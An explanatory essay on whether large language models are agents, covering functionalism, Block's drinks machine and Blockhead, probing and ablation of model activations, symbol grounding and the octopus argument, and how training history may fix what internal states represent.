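# Computational Representationalism and Whether Large Language Models Are Agents

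## What is the view, and how does it lead to the claim that language models are agents?

Computational representationalism is the view that having a mind depends on how a system's inputs, outputs and internal states relate to one another. On this view, the internal states represent things, and thinking is computation over those representations. The name is a descriptive label that no school of philosophers uses for itself. The nearest established term is "computation-representation functionalism", which Ned Block (2007) uses in *What Is Functionalism?*, an essay first published in 1980. Block's term refers to a style of psychological explanation that provides something like a computer program for the mind. Computational representationalism is also a claim about what minds are.

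The view does not require neurons, so a machine could in principle meet its conditions. This possibility was mostly theoretical until large language models appeared, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These programs learn by predicting text, and in doing so they seem to have formed models of some of what the text describes, including the people in it. Anyone who holds the view can therefore argue for the surprising conclusion that such a program knows things and acts for reasons. The case for this takes more steps than it first appears to, starting with a twentieth-century argument about what words like "thirst" and "belief" refer to.

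### From behaviour to roles

In the 1920s the psychologist John B. Watson proposed that behaviour has no mental causes. B. F. Skinner later built a programme on this idea, in which psychology should only catalogue the laws that connect stimuli with responses. Philosophers mostly preferred a milder form, logical behaviourism, which keeps mental words but translates them into if-then statements about behaviour. Jerry Fodor's *Scientific American* article *The Mind-Body Problem* (1981) gives the example of translating "Smith is thirsty" into something like "if there were water available, Smith would drink some".

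The translation runs into trouble because its if-clause has to mention the beliefs and desires it was supposed to remove. Someone who wants an ice-cream cone will reach for one only if she knows that it is ice cream and has no stronger wish to lose weight. Block thinks a different argument, published by the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1963, refuted the theory. Putnam imagined a community of perfect actors who feel pain but, by natural law, have exactly the behavioural dispositions of people who feel none. We can also imagine perfect pretenders, who have the dispositions of people in pain without feeling any. If both cases make sense, no disposition to behave is either necessary or sufficient for pain.

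The rival identity theory equates each type of mental state with a type of brain state. This makes mental states real causes again, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it also implies that no creature with a brain unlike ours could share our beliefs or sensations, however similar its behaviour and internal organisation. Fodor saw no reason to rule out pain in Martians made of silicon, if the silicon were organised in the right way.

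Functionalists define a mental state by its causal relations to inputs, outputs and other internal states, and leave open what the system is made of. In Fodor's account, a headache is the kind of state that arises from overwork or eye strain, causes a desire to be rid of it, and disposes people to take aspirin if they believe it helps. A behaviourist could not have allowed the definition to mention that belief. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares mental states to mousetraps, which are defined by what they do, and contrasts them with diamonds, which are defined by their material. Most functionalists still expect every particular human pain to be a brain event, but they think it is a pain because of its causal relations, not because it occurs in a brain.

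Putnam reached this view by thinking about computers. A Turing machine, Alan Turing's abstract model of computation, reads and writes symbols on a tape, one square at a time, and has a finite number of internal states. For each combination of state and symbol, a table specifies what the machine does and which state it enters next. In 1960, Putnam compared mental states to these machine states without claiming they were the same thing. By 1967, he had come close to saying that mental states are states of this kind.

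### A drinks machine with two states

Block and Fodor both use a drinks machine to show how a role can define a state. In Fodor's version, a drink costs 10 cents. The machine accepts nickels (5 cents) and dimes (10 cents) and has two internal states, S1 and S2.

| Coin | Machine in S1 | Machine in S2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nickel | Gives nothing, goes to S2 | Gives a drink, goes to S1 |
| Dime | Gives a drink, stays in S1 | Gives a drink and a nickel, goes to S1 |

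An engineer would say that S2 is the state of having 5 cents in credit, but the table neither mentions credit nor depends on it. The table defines S1 as whatever state makes the machine respond to a nickel by giving nothing and moving to S2, and to a dime by giving a drink and staying in S1. It defines S2 in the same way. Each definition names the other state, but they aren't circular, because the table introduces both states together and assumes only that we already understand coins, drinks and moves between states.

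Fodor compares this machine with a simpler one that takes only dimes and has a single state, in which it gives a drink when it receives a dime. A behaviourist would be content with the simpler machine. In the two-state machine, the effect of a nickel depends on the machine's state when the nickel arrives. The parts can be anything: wheels and levers, diodes, or, in Block's example, components scattered around the world that communicate by radio.

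Block suggests, for the sake of illustration, calling the two states of his own machine "$1-desire" and "$.50-desire", and adds at once that no functionalist thinks a Coke machine desires anything. The claim concerns a vastly more complex table. He also gives a general recipe, which goes back to the philosopher David Lewis. Take a psychological theory, replace each mental term in it with a variable, and assert that states standing in those relations exist. Block's example is a deliberately ridiculous theory on which pin pricks cause pain, pain causes worry and loud noises, and worry causes brow wrinkling. The definition of pain is then:

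*y* is in pain if and only if there are states *x*₁ and *x*₂ such that pin pricks cause *x*₁, *x*₁ causes both *x*₂ and loud noises, *x*₂ causes brow wrinkling, and *y* is in *x*₁.

A behaviourist would welcome the absence of mental words on the right-hand side, but would object to the definition's implication that inner states exist and have effects. Block acknowledges a weakness in the definition, which is that it seems conceivable that something could have a state with exactly this causal role and feel no pain.

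Suppose someone shouts "one" at a bucket of water, waits, and shouts "one" again. With some ingenuity, we could pair the bucket's successive physical conditions with the successive states of a machine that announces whether it has received an odd or even number of ones. This pairing doesn't show that the bucket has counted anything. *What is Functionalism?* (Block 1996), an encyclopedia entry with the same title as the older essay, explains that a system with the machine's states must also be one that would have gone into a different state, and given a different output, if the input had been different. This further condition matters for neural networks because finding a pattern inside a network that matches some state of the world is weak evidence on its own. Researchers therefore also alter the pattern and check whether the output changes accordingly.

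### What representation adds

Mousetraps and drinks machines have functional definitions but no minds, so having a mind must take something more. Fodor considered two things that might be missing. One is qualitative content, the felt character of an experience such as seeing red. He thought this was a serious difficulty for functionalism, since two people's colour experiences might have all the same causes and effects and yet have red and green swapped. The other is intentional content, the property of being about something, which he thought functionalists had handled much better. Intentional content is also the kind that bears on knowledge and goals. One can ask whether a language model believes something without first settling whether it feels anything, although some philosophers doubt that the two questions can be separated so easily.

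Fodor's example of intentional content is Enrico's belief that Galileo was Italian. The belief is about Galileo, and it is true if and only if Galileo was Italian. A mousetrap is not about anything and cannot be false. Besides mental states, only symbols have this kind of content, so Fodor proposed that there are symbols in the head, called mental representations, and that believing something is a relation to one of them. In another paper, he gives the example of thinking that Marvin is melancholy, which requires standing in some relation to a representation with that content. Hoping that Marvin is melancholy would involve the same representation in a different role.

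The view has support beyond the analogy. A functional theory of pain can list pain among a handful of other states, but a theory of belief cannot list every belief, because there is arguably no upper limit to the number of things a person could believe. People who can hold one belief can also hold related ones. For example, anyone who can believe that Mary loves John can believe that John loves Mary. As Block reports, Fodor argued that only a "language of thought" could explain this. Such a language would be a system of structured symbols in the brain whose parts recombine as words do in sentences.

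The computational half of the view, called the computational theory of mind, explains how operations on such symbols could amount to thinking. A Turing machine responds only to the shapes of symbols, not their meanings, but with the right table of rules it will always go from "P and Q" to "P", which is true whenever "P and Q" is. If a psychologist can express a theory as a program for such a machine, the theory doesn't rely on an intelligent being inside the head to do the thinking. Computational representationalism combines the computational theory of mind with functionalism and mental representations.

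The view as defined at the start requires representations but, unlike Fodor's, does not require them to resemble sentences, which makes it easier to apply to neural networks. A representation, on this view, is an internal state that carries information about something, that the system uses because it carries that information, and that can be wrong. There are several competing accounts of what determines the content of such a state.

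### Could behaviour be enough after all?

We could describe what the drinks machine does without mentioning inner states, by listing each sequence of coins with its result. One nickel gets nothing, two nickels get a drink, a nickel and then a dime get a drink and a nickel back, and so on for longer sequences. Why not describe a mind this way too, and leave out inner states?

Block has a thought experiment about a list of this kind. Turing proposed in 1950 that we judge a machine by whether its typed conversation can pass for a person's. *The Mind as the Software of the Brain* discusses this proposal as an attempt to define intelligence by behaviour. In the thought experiment, a large team writes down every possible conversation up to a certain length and chooses a sensible reply at every point. A machine stores the results, and when someone types to it, it finds the entry that matches the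 conversation so far and prints the stored reply. Philosophers call this machine Blockhead. It would pass Turing's test for as long as its entries lasted, but it only matches strings, and any good sense in its replies comes from the team.

Nobody will ever build such a lookup table, because it would need too many entries. For conversations of only 100 tokens (the units in which language models handle text, roughly words or pieces of words) and a vocabulary of 50,000, it would need 50,000¹⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁴⁷⁰. The observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's argument requires only that the table be possible in principle. If a system could behave intelligently throughout while having no intelligence, then intelligence does not consist in the behaviour.

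Alter, Howell and Kind, in *Blockhead*, present the example as an objection to functionalism. It counts against functionalists who ask for little more than the right outputs, but those who take inner states seriously can agree with Block. In *Troubles with Functionalism*, Block notes that a system might have the right input-output relations and still lack a given desire, because functionalism requires the right internal states too. Blockhead's internal organisation is wrong. A person's belief that Paris is in France is one state that affects her answers to thousands of different questions, and if she lost it, all those answers would change together. Blockhead has a separate entry for each answer, so changing one leaves the rest as they were.

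Interpretationists resist the example because they hold that a system has beliefs and desires if ascribing them best explains its behaviour, whatever is inside it. Daniel Dennett's version, the best known, relies on a strategy he calls the "intentional stance". To use it, we work out what a system ought to believe given its situation and what it ought to want, and then predict that it will do what is rational given those beliefs and desires. People playing against a chess program do this when they suppose that it wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen, instead of reading its code. Dennett thinks that any system whose behaviour this strategy predicts reliably and richly is a believer in the only sense there is.

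Donald Davidson reached a related position by asking how someone could come to understand a speaker of a completely unfamiliar language. The interpreter must work out the speaker's beliefs and the meanings of her words at the same time, which is possible only by assuming that she is mostly consistent and mostly right. Davidson held that there is nothing more to what the speaker believes and means than what a fully informed interpreter could learn in this way. His requirements for having beliefs were much stricter than Dennett's, since he thought a believer must have a language and understand that a belief can be mistaken.

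The plainest reading of interpretationism implies that Blockhead has beliefs. An interpretationist can accept that, or answer that intuitions about a machine bigger than the universe are unreliable. The second answer seems reasonable, but it doesn't refute Block's argument of principle. The disagreement matters in practice for language models, because an interpretationist can decide whether a model has beliefs by studying its behavior over a wide enough range of situations, while a computational representationalist has to examine its internal workings.

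### How a language model works

A language model takes a text and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary that might come next. The vocabulary usually has tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand tokens. The model turns each token of the text into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers, typically dozens. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier positions to the list at each position, and another mechanism transforms each list separately. The model uses the final list at the last position to compute a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. A program then picks a token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

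Most of the evidence about what goes on inside language models depends on distinguishing two sets of numbers, the weights and the activations. The *weights* determine how each layer transforms its input. A model has billions of them or more, and they are set by training and normally stay the same from one conversation to the next. The *activations* are the temporary numbers that pass through the layers while the model processes a particular text. The weights correspond to the drinks machine's table, and the activations to its states. The comparison is imperfect because the drinks machine keeps only its current state, with no record of which coins it has received. A language model has the whole text so far available at every step, as Blockhead does, and could recompute all its activations from that text.

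Training begins with random weights. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability *p* to the token that actually came next. The penalty is −log *p*, which is close to zero when *p* is close to 1, about 0.69 when *p* is one half, and about 4.6 when *p* is one in a hundred. The training procedure adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the penalty, and repeats this over trillions of tokens. The result is a *base model*, which only continues text. Given a question, it may produce an answer or more questions, as if the first had come from an exam paper.

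No one programs facts about the world into the model during training, but keeping track of some facts would help it predict text. To predict the next move in the written record of a chess game, it helps to keep track of the board, and to predict what a character in a novel will say, it helps to keep track of what she has found out. Whether training produces models that do this is an empirical question. A model cannot work by looking up each text in a stored table, because even a trillion weights give it only 10¹² numbers in which to store what it learned, too few to hold an entry for each of 10⁴⁷⁰ possible texts. Most of the longer texts that people give it will also never have occurred in its training data. It must therefore compute its outputs from something more compact, though this might still be a collection of shortcuts and rules of thumb that represents very little.

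Developers usually train a base model further before releasing it as a product, using examples of good answers, people's ratings of the model's answers, or rewards for solving problems correctly. This *post-training* turns the base model into an assistant or a problem solver and gives it a regular *character* to speak as, a named assistant with a certain manner and things it declines to do.

A *language agent* is a system that contains a language model. An ordinary program gives the model a task and a description of some tools, such as a web search or the ability to run code. When the model writes a request to use a tool, the program carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and calls the model again. This loop may run for hundreds of steps, and many systems also keep notes in files so that information isn't lost when the text grows too long. Engineers use "agent" here to mean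 a system that carries out tasks with many steps. Such a system may or may not be an agent in the philosophical sense, which is something that acts for reasons.

### The argument

The case for calling these systems agents in the philosopher's sense has four steps.

1. Knowledge and agency are functional properties: a system has them because of the roles that its internal states play, whatever it consists of.
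2. Trained language models have internal states that represent the world and other agents.
3. Those states play the roles of belief and goal.
4. So the models, or the systems built on them, are agents.

Only the first premise is purely philosophical. The second and third mix philosophical questions (what counts as representing, what role a belief plays) with questions that experiments can answer. Each premise has serious critics.

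The philosopher John Searle rejected the first premise. His Chinese room argument holds that running a program is never enough for understanding. For people who agree with him, no discovery about the insides of a language model will make a difference. Others accept the first premise but doubt the second, because they suspect that language models use only shortcuts and rules of thumb.

Someone can accept the second premise and reject the third. A weather simulation contains states that track a storm, but hardly anyone thinks it believes a storm is coming, because nothing in it uses those states to decide what to do. The third premise also covers both beliefs and goals, and a model might have something that works like belief but nothing that works like a goal, in which case it would not be an agent. Representing other agents' goals does not give a model goals of its own, just as a novelist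 can represent a character's desire for revenge in great detail without wanting revenge herself.

Even the last step is open to doubt, because agency may require more than beliefs and goals, such as a body or some stake in how things turn out. It is also unclear whether the agent would be the network with its fixed weights, the character that speaks in a conversation, or the whole loop of model, tools and notes. An argument that works for one of these may fail for the others. An interpretationist may reach the conclusion from behaviour alone, without the second premise.

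People who make or attack this argument often speak of *genuine* agency, meaning agency that a system has in its own right. The word excludes two kinds of case. In the first, describing something as an agent is only a convenience. We say that a thermostat is trying to keep the room warm, but we could describe the switch just as well without saying so. In the second, a system's purposes come from someone else, as Blockhead's good sense comes from the people who wrote its entries. Dennett would have objected to the first contrast, since on his view an ascription that is useful enough for prediction is not a *mere* convenience. The second contrast is hard to apply. A language agent that books a flight gets its goal from the user and its general helpfulness from the company that trained it. But a travel agent's clerk also gets the goal from a customer and much of her helpfulness from an employer,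 and nobody concludes that she is not an agent. So the origin of a goal cannot settle whether a system is a genuine agent, and much depends on what the system does with the goal.

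## When does a state inside a network represent something?

Engineers call almost any pattern of activations between a network's input and its output a "representation". Language models represent things by definition in this sense, but nothing about knowledge or agency follows. *Representation in large language models* (Yetman 2025) cites the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that this usage reduces the representational theory of mind to the idea that some inner states are causally relevant to what a system does. Philosophers usually require, in addition, that the state carry information about something, that the system use that information, and that the state be capable of being wrong. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding 2023) turns each requirement into an experiment on a language model.

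Grammatical number is a simple test case. After "The keys to the cabinet", a good model gives "are" a higher probability than "is", even though the nearest noun, "cabinet", is singular. Something in the model seems to track the subject's number across the words in between. Does some pattern of its activations represent the subject as plural?

### Information

Smoke carries information about fire. Fred Dretske gave a strict definition in 1981, on which a state carries the information that *p* only if the probability of *p*, given that state and the right background conditions, is 1. Others ask only that the state make *p* more probable. A common measure for the looser idea is mutual information:

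*I*(*Z*; *h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z* | *h*)

Here *Z* is the property of interest, such as whether a sentence's subject is singular or plural, and *h* is a pattern of activations. *H*(*Z*) is the uncertainty about *Z*, in bits, before *h* is known, and *H*(*Z* | *h*) is the uncertainty that remains once *h* is known. If half the sentences in a collection have plural subjects, *H*(*Z*) is one bit.

Researchers estimate this quantity with a probe. They run the model on thousands of sentences whose subjects they have already labelled singular or plural, record the activations at one layer, and train a small classifier to predict the label from the activations. They then test the classifier on new sentences, half with singular subjects and half with plural. If it is right 95 per cent of the time, at most 0.29 bits of uncertainty about the label remain, so the activations carry at least 0.71 of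 the possible 1 bit. This figure is a minimum because a better probe might extract more.

A high score does not prove that the network has worked out the subject's number. The sentence contains all the information needed to determine the number, and the network computes its activations from the sentence, so a powerful enough probe could do the grammatical analysis itself. Belinkov's survey *Probing Classifiers* (2021) notes that researchers have taken good probe performance as a sign of the quality of a network's representations, or of how readable or extractable the information is, and cautions that the right inference is less obvious. Researchers usually keep the probe simple, often just a weighted sum of the activations, so that it can only pick up information that the network has already put in an accessible form. This helps, but a simple probe can still find information that the network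 never uses.

### Use

To find out whether the model uses the information, a researcher removes it, an operation Harding calls "ablation", and checks how the model's prediction of the verb changes. An example comes from one of her paper's referees. If the model, having read "the man with the children", gives 99 per cent to "is" and 1 per cent to "are", and after the ablation gives 50 per cent to each, that is evidence that it was relying on a record of the subject's number. If it instead gives 99 per cent to "was" and 1 per cent to "were" after the ablation, the prediction may be worse, because the tense is wrong, but it still strongly favours a singular verb. A worse prediction therefore proves little unless it is worse in the way we would expect from losing the subject's number.

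The same activations carry information about many things at once, which makes it difficult to remove one property without affecting others. An intervention meant to erase grammatical number might also disrupt information about which words belong together, and the model would then get the verb wrong for an unrelated reason. Harding therefore requires that probes for *other* properties give nearly the same predictions before and after the intervention. Researchers can't check every other property and have to choose the ones that figure in plausible rival explanations, so the evidence that a model uses the information comes in degrees. The evidence is good for grammatical number. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, describe work by Lasri and colleagues in which erasing number information from a model's activations directly impaired its ability to make verbs agree.

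### Error

If correlation settles content, it is hard to explain how a state can misrepresent. Suppose a state occurs in a frog's brain when a fly passes, and occasionally when a bee does. The state correlates better with flies-or-bees than with flies, so on this view it represents flies-or-bees and is correct every time. Yet we would naturally say that it represents flies and that the frog is mistaken about the bee. Dretske's strict definition makes the problem sharper, because a state can carry the information that there is a fly only when there is a fly. He answered by tying a state's content to the information it carries at the end of a learning period, which allows it to be wrong afterwards. Looking at how the frog uses the state doesn't help either, since the frog snaps at both insects.

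Language models raise the same puzzle. Suppose a model is given "The key to the cabinets" and continues with "are", and a probe finds the pattern that usually goes with plural subjects. The model may have misrepresented the subject as plural, or it may have correctly represented that a plural noun is nearby. Further probing will not settle which, because both descriptions fit the same activations and effects.

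The most popular solution appeals to function. A heart that fails to pump is still a heart, because its function is to pump, and natural selection explains why it has that function. Likewise, a state's content depends on the function its history has given it. Ruth Millikan focuses on the state's "consumer", the part of the system that acts on it. The frog's snapping helped its ancestors only when it caught food, so a state that triggers a snap at something inedible is wrong. Karen Neander puts more weight on the "producer", the mechanism that generates the state. Philosophers who share her approach usually deny that a state misrepresents when its producer works properly and the problem lies in the environment, so a frog with good eyes that snaps at a very fly-like bee may not have made an error.

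Nicholas Shea's account is the easiest to apply to machines, because it lets learning, as well as evolution, determine what counts as success. On his view, an outcome is a success if outcomes of that kind helped to create or reinforce the behaviour that produces it. Training a language model fits this description closely. The adjustments that made the model sensitive to grammatical number persisted because they made the right verb more probable, and the right verb depends on the subject, not on the last noun before the verb. So in "The key to the cabinets are", the plural pattern is a mistake because the subject, "key", is singular.

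With that standard in place, a researcher can run Harding's third test on a model's actual errors. She finds a sentence where the model writes a plural verb after a singular subject, and checks the probe. If the probe reads "plural", she shifts the activations until it reads "singular", changing as little other information as possible. If the model then writes a singular verb, the internal error probably caused the wrong verb. If the probe read "singular" from the start, the fault probably lay elsewhere in the processing. If those activations carried no information about number in any sentence, they could not misrepresent it.

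Yetman would leave out this third test, the ability to misrepresent. He offers four conditions that are together sufficient for representation: the state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables behaviour that deals robustly with the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. His reason for omitting the test is that a representation explains success or failure only together with the procedure that uses it. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. That seems right, and it is a good reason not to blame every failure on misrepresentation. But the example assumes that the map is of Toronto and that it is accurate. Something has to settle those facts, and Yetman defers the question of how content is fixed. He can detect representations without the third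 test, but judging whether a model's representation is *true* requires a standard of correctness.

### Maps and mere resemblance

A state might also get its content the way the map does. Distances on the map correspond to distances in the city, and perhaps some patterns inside a network represent through a similar correspondence. On structural-correspondence accounts, a set of internal states represents a domain partly because the relations among the states preserve the relations among the things in the domain. The two sets of relations can be of different kinds, so closeness between two patterns of activation could stand for similarity between two colours.

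Abdou and colleagues looked for this kind of correspondence in 2021. They gave colour words to three language models and compared the resulting activations with a standard three-dimensional coordinate scheme for the colours. Words for similar colours produced similar activations, though the match was modest but statistically significant. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, thinks it would be premature to conclude that the models represent colours. Structural correspondences are everywhere, for much the same reason that an ingenious person can pair the states of a bucket of water with those of a counting machine. Distances between patterns in a frog's brain might by chance mirror distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the frog would not therefore represent the asteroids.

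The system has to *exploit* the correspondence. Williams, following Shea, divides this into two requirements. The first is that later processing must respond to the relation. Neurons might differ slightly in hue, but nothing in the brain responds to those differences, so they represent nothing. Language models seem to respond to some relations between activations. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that when a model answers a question about the capital of Poland, certain layers add a vector (a list of numbers) to the activations, and that without this addition the model would output "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". When they added the same vector in other contexts, it pushed the model from "China" towards "Beijing" and from "Somalia" towards "Mogadishu". Often it only moved the right city up the list of candidates, and in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect, so the vector is not the whole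 mechanism.

The second requirement is that the system succeeds *because* its internal structure matches the external one. This is much harder to establish for a model trained on text, because text has a structure of its own. Writers use "turquoise" and "navy" in patterns that partly mirror the similarities between colours. If a model tracked only those patterns, its internal structure would still resemble the space of colours as a by-product.

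Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model exploits the structure of actual capitals or the structure of word co-occurrence. The two differ in places, since the word "Australia" probably appears near "Sydney" more often than near "Canberra". A researcher could push the model's activations towards one structure, then towards the other, and see which change improves its performance more. Chen and colleagues did half of this in 2023. When they pushed a model's activations for a city away from those that a probe associated with its true coordinates, the model became markedly worse at naming the city's country. Pushing them closer helped only a little. They did not test the structure of word co-occurrence, so the model may have been exploiting something that only correlates with geography.

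Goldstein and Levinstein are more confident in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026). They consider informational, causal, structural and selection-based theories and argue that language models meet the main condition of each. But their evidence for the different conditions comes from different studies. They rely on a small model of the board game Othello for the informational condition, and on colours and directions for the structural one. Their argument would be more convincing if one state in one model met all the conditions. Grammatical number comes close, but it is a feature of text.

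### The dictionary and the octopus

The symbol grounding problem raises the question of whether a model that has only received text can represent anything else. Stevan Harnad, who named the problem in 1990, compared a system that has only symbols to someone trying to learn what words mean from a dictionary alone. Each definition leads the learner to more words and never to the things they refer to. Replacing words with vectors does not by itself solve this problem.

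Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated this worry with a story in 2020. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, send each other messages through an underwater telegraph cable. A clever octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is good at statistics and gradually learns which signals tend to follow which. It then cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders as the other would have. It can reply suitably to a message that mentions coconuts, but it has no experience of coconuts and no way to connect the signal with the fruit. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on the form of language cannot learn meaning. They were writing about understanding language, but the same doubt extends to the octopus's internal states, which can't be about coconuts if nothing connects them to coconuts.

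A year later Bender and several colleagues gave critics a catchier label, "stochastic parrots", for systems that string words together by probability without regard to meaning. If the charge is that models merely repeat what they have stored, it is false. Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, uses a line of Shakespeare with the last word missing: "Look in thy mirror and tell the face thou". A model that has memorised the sonnet will supply "viewest". But most models can memorise only a small fraction of their training text, so they must predict missing words in the rest some other way. Søgaard thinks that such guessing requires semantics. That goes too far, since a model might compress its training text into a great many shallow regularities, and models do sometimes fail when someone rewords a familiar problem. Even a complete refutation of the parroting charge would not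 answer Bender and Koller's doubt about coconuts, because they describe their octopus as skilled at detecting statistical patterns, not as merely repeating what it has stored.

One reply to the octopus thought experiment is that speakers can refer to things through other people's use of words. Most of us can refer to Galileo although we never met him and know little about him. According to Saul Kripke, this is because our use of the name stands at the end of a chain of uses that leads back to the man. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model may also stand at the end of such chains, provided that it counts as part of the community that uses the words. Kripke also required each speaker to *intend* to use the name as the previous speaker did, and it is unclear whether a model intends anything. Millière and Buckner report that some philosophers think engineers' design of a model takes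 the place of such an intention, while others think mechanical repetition is enough.

All this may well show that a model's *sentences* are about Galileo, but it is much weaker evidence that states inside the model represent him. A photocopy of a letter about Galileo is also about Galileo, though no state of the photocopier represents him. One could try to connect internal states to things through words, since a pattern of activations correlates with the word "coconut", which correlates with coconuts. But Williams points out that the second correlation is often poor, because people constantly write about things that are absent, past, imaginary or merely possible.

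Another reply is that meaning does not always depend on contact with things. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine" are meaningful, although nobody can point to a referent for either. Piantadosi and Hill suggest that concepts get their content from their relations to other concepts, and that text is full of evidence about those relations. This is more plausible for terms like "justice" than for words like "coconut", which name physical objects. It is also unclear whether the statistical links a model learns are the inferential links the theory requires. Block's version of the theory includes links to perception and action, which a text-only model lacks.

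Søgaard argues from empirical evidence that a model's word vectors for one language are arranged much like those for another. Programs have extracted bilingual dictionaries by matching the two arrangements without supervision. A similar resemblance holds between language models and models trained on images. So if the octopus also had states learned from pictures of the island, it might be able to match the coconut signal to the coconuts. Søgaard calls this "weak" referential semantics because it aligns one representation with another, not directly with the world. A structure has only a potential connection with coconuts until something matches it to them.

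The philosophers Stoljar and Zhang raise a related worry, that a model trained on text could think only about words. Everything such a model receives does concern which words occur with which, but evidence about one thing can support thoughts about another. A historian of ancient Rome may work entirely from documents, and her thoughts are still about Rome. However, she already knows that documents describe things, and a model would have to learn this from the documents alone. So neither the argument nor the comparison with the historian settles whether a model's states are about anything beyond words.

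Ruyant's conclusion in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* sounds like Stoljar and Zhang's, but it answers a different question. He treats the whole language model like a scientific model or a city map, and asks what it represents *for the people who use it*. He answers that it represents a class of appropriate texts, which the model's makers define through their choices in training. Even if he is right, some state inside the model could still represent the capital of Poland.

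### What does training select for?

Theories of function can explain error, but they also give sceptics their best argument. If history fixes the function of a state, and training is the relevant history, then content depends on what training rewarded. Patrick Butlin objected in 2021 that next-token prediction rewards the wrong thing. In Williams's example, Poland moves its capital to Kraków, the news spreads slowly, and a model goes on completing "The capital of Poland is" with "Warsaw". That answer is now wrong, but it still correctly predicts what people write, and initial training rewards only correct predictions, even when the predicted text is false. On this view, Chen and colleagues should not have scored their models on correct answers about cities, because those models had only learned to predict text.

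Millière and Buckner warn against the "redescription fallacy" of inferring that a trained model only predicts tokens from the fact that training minimised its prediction error. The training objective describes what the adjustments to the model improved, not how the resulting model works. Natural selection favoured frogs that left more descendants, but frogs can still have states whose function is to detect flies, because detecting flies is how those states helped frogs reproduce. In the same way, a state in a language model might have the function of tracking which city is the capital because doing so improved the model's predictions. Williams imagines a model continuing a text by someone with a poor grasp of geography. The model might start from the real capitals and then adjust its answer away from the truth.

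This reply shows that Butlin's objection does not rule out content about the world, but not that any particular model has such content. A model could go straight from the words for countries to the words for cities, with no intermediate state whose function is to match the facts. Finding out whether a model has such a state requires the kind of intervention that Williams describes.

Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, look instead to post-training. In one common method, people compare pairs of answers, a second network learns to predict which answer they will prefer, and its scores guide further training of the language model. Raters are often told to favour answers that are honest and helpful. If they mark down "Sydney" as the capital of Australia because it is false, its falsity helps determine which internal states persist. Those states acquire the function of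 representing the world correctly. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) adds that Mollo and Millière allow that some models can achieve this in limited domains without human feedback.

The argument is good for questions whose answers the raters know. A rater who doesn't know the capital of Australia may reward whichever answer sounds right, and training then selects for sounding right. The frog's case also suggests that what counts is the factor that made the difference to selection. Post-training on problems with checkable solutions avoids this weakness for the subjects it covers, since it rewards correctness itself.

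Søgaard objects that a theory of this kind can assign different contents to identical models. Suppose a model is already so good that feedback changes none of its weights, and someone kept a copy from before the feedback. On this theory, the model that received feedback refers to the world and the copy doesn't, although they work in exactly the same way. Developers copy models all the time, so the case is realistic. A defender can answer that functions always depend on history, and that a lump of tissue exactly like a heart would have no function either if it had formed by chance. But this answer is awkward for anyone who wants to combine the theory with functionalism. The two models share every causal relation among inputs, outputs and internal states, so if only one of them represents Canberra, those relations do not fix what a state represents. A functionalist can widen the relevant role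 to include links with the outside world and the past, or prefer an account on which content depends only on how the system works now. The first option gives up some of the independence from origins that made functionalism attractive for machines.

### Images and actions

Developers now train many models on images as well as text, and some systems act on the world. Harnad's problem and the octopus argument are much weaker against such systems, because both depend on the system having only words. An octopus with a camera on the beach would have some way to connect the signal with the fruit. The suggestion that a model could think only about words also loses its premise. The charge of parroting is unaffected, since a model could rely on shallow regularities in images as easily as in text.

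Butlin's objection is harder to avoid. A model that learns to predict the captions of photographs gets better information about coconuts, but its training may still have selected for tracking patterns in photographs and captions rather than coconuts. Millière and Buckner conclude that images and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for representing the world. They think the right training history matters instead, and that a text-only model could have it.

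Action can supply that history more directly. Williams mentions SayCan, a robot system from 2022 that contains a language model. When asked for help with a spilled drink, it breaks the request into steps, finds a sponge, picks it up and wipes the spill. If training rewarded a system for removing the spill, then states that tracked sponges would persist *because* they tracked sponges, and Butlin's objection would fail for those states. Merely connecting a finished model to a robot or a search engine doesn't have this effect. The model gets new information, but its weights don't change, and on these theories the functions that training gave them don't change either.

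## Do language models model the world their text describes?

Keeping track of the board helps a model predict the moves in a chess game, and there is a general argument that tracking the world should help with other text too. Every text has a source, such as a game, a taxi journey or a person with opinions. What the source produces next depends on its current state, but a reader sees only what it has produced so far. A good predictor therefore has to infer that state from the text.

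### Guessing a hidden state

Suppose a machine prints 1s and 0s. It is in one of two hidden states, A or B. In A it prints "1" with probability 0.8, and in B with probability 0.2. After each symbol it stays in the same state with probability 0.9 and otherwise switches. Someone who knows how the machine works, but sees only the printout, wants to predict the next symbol.

At the start, A and B are equally likely. If the machine prints "1", Bayes' rule gives the probability that it was in A:

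0.5 × 0.8 / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.80

The machine may then have switched, which lowers the figure:

0.80 × 0.9 + 0.20 × 0.1 = 0.74

A second "1" raises it again:

0.74 × 0.8 / (0.74 × 0.8 + 0.26 × 0.2) = 0.92

Meanwhile the probability that the next symbol will be a "1" has gone from 0.50 to 0.64 to 0.70. Counting the 1s is not enough to make these predictions. After "0" then "1", the probability of A is 0.58, but after "1" then "0" it is 0.42, because the latest symbol is better evidence about the machine's present state. The predictor needs to remember only the probability of A, because the rest of the printout so far adds no information about what comes next.

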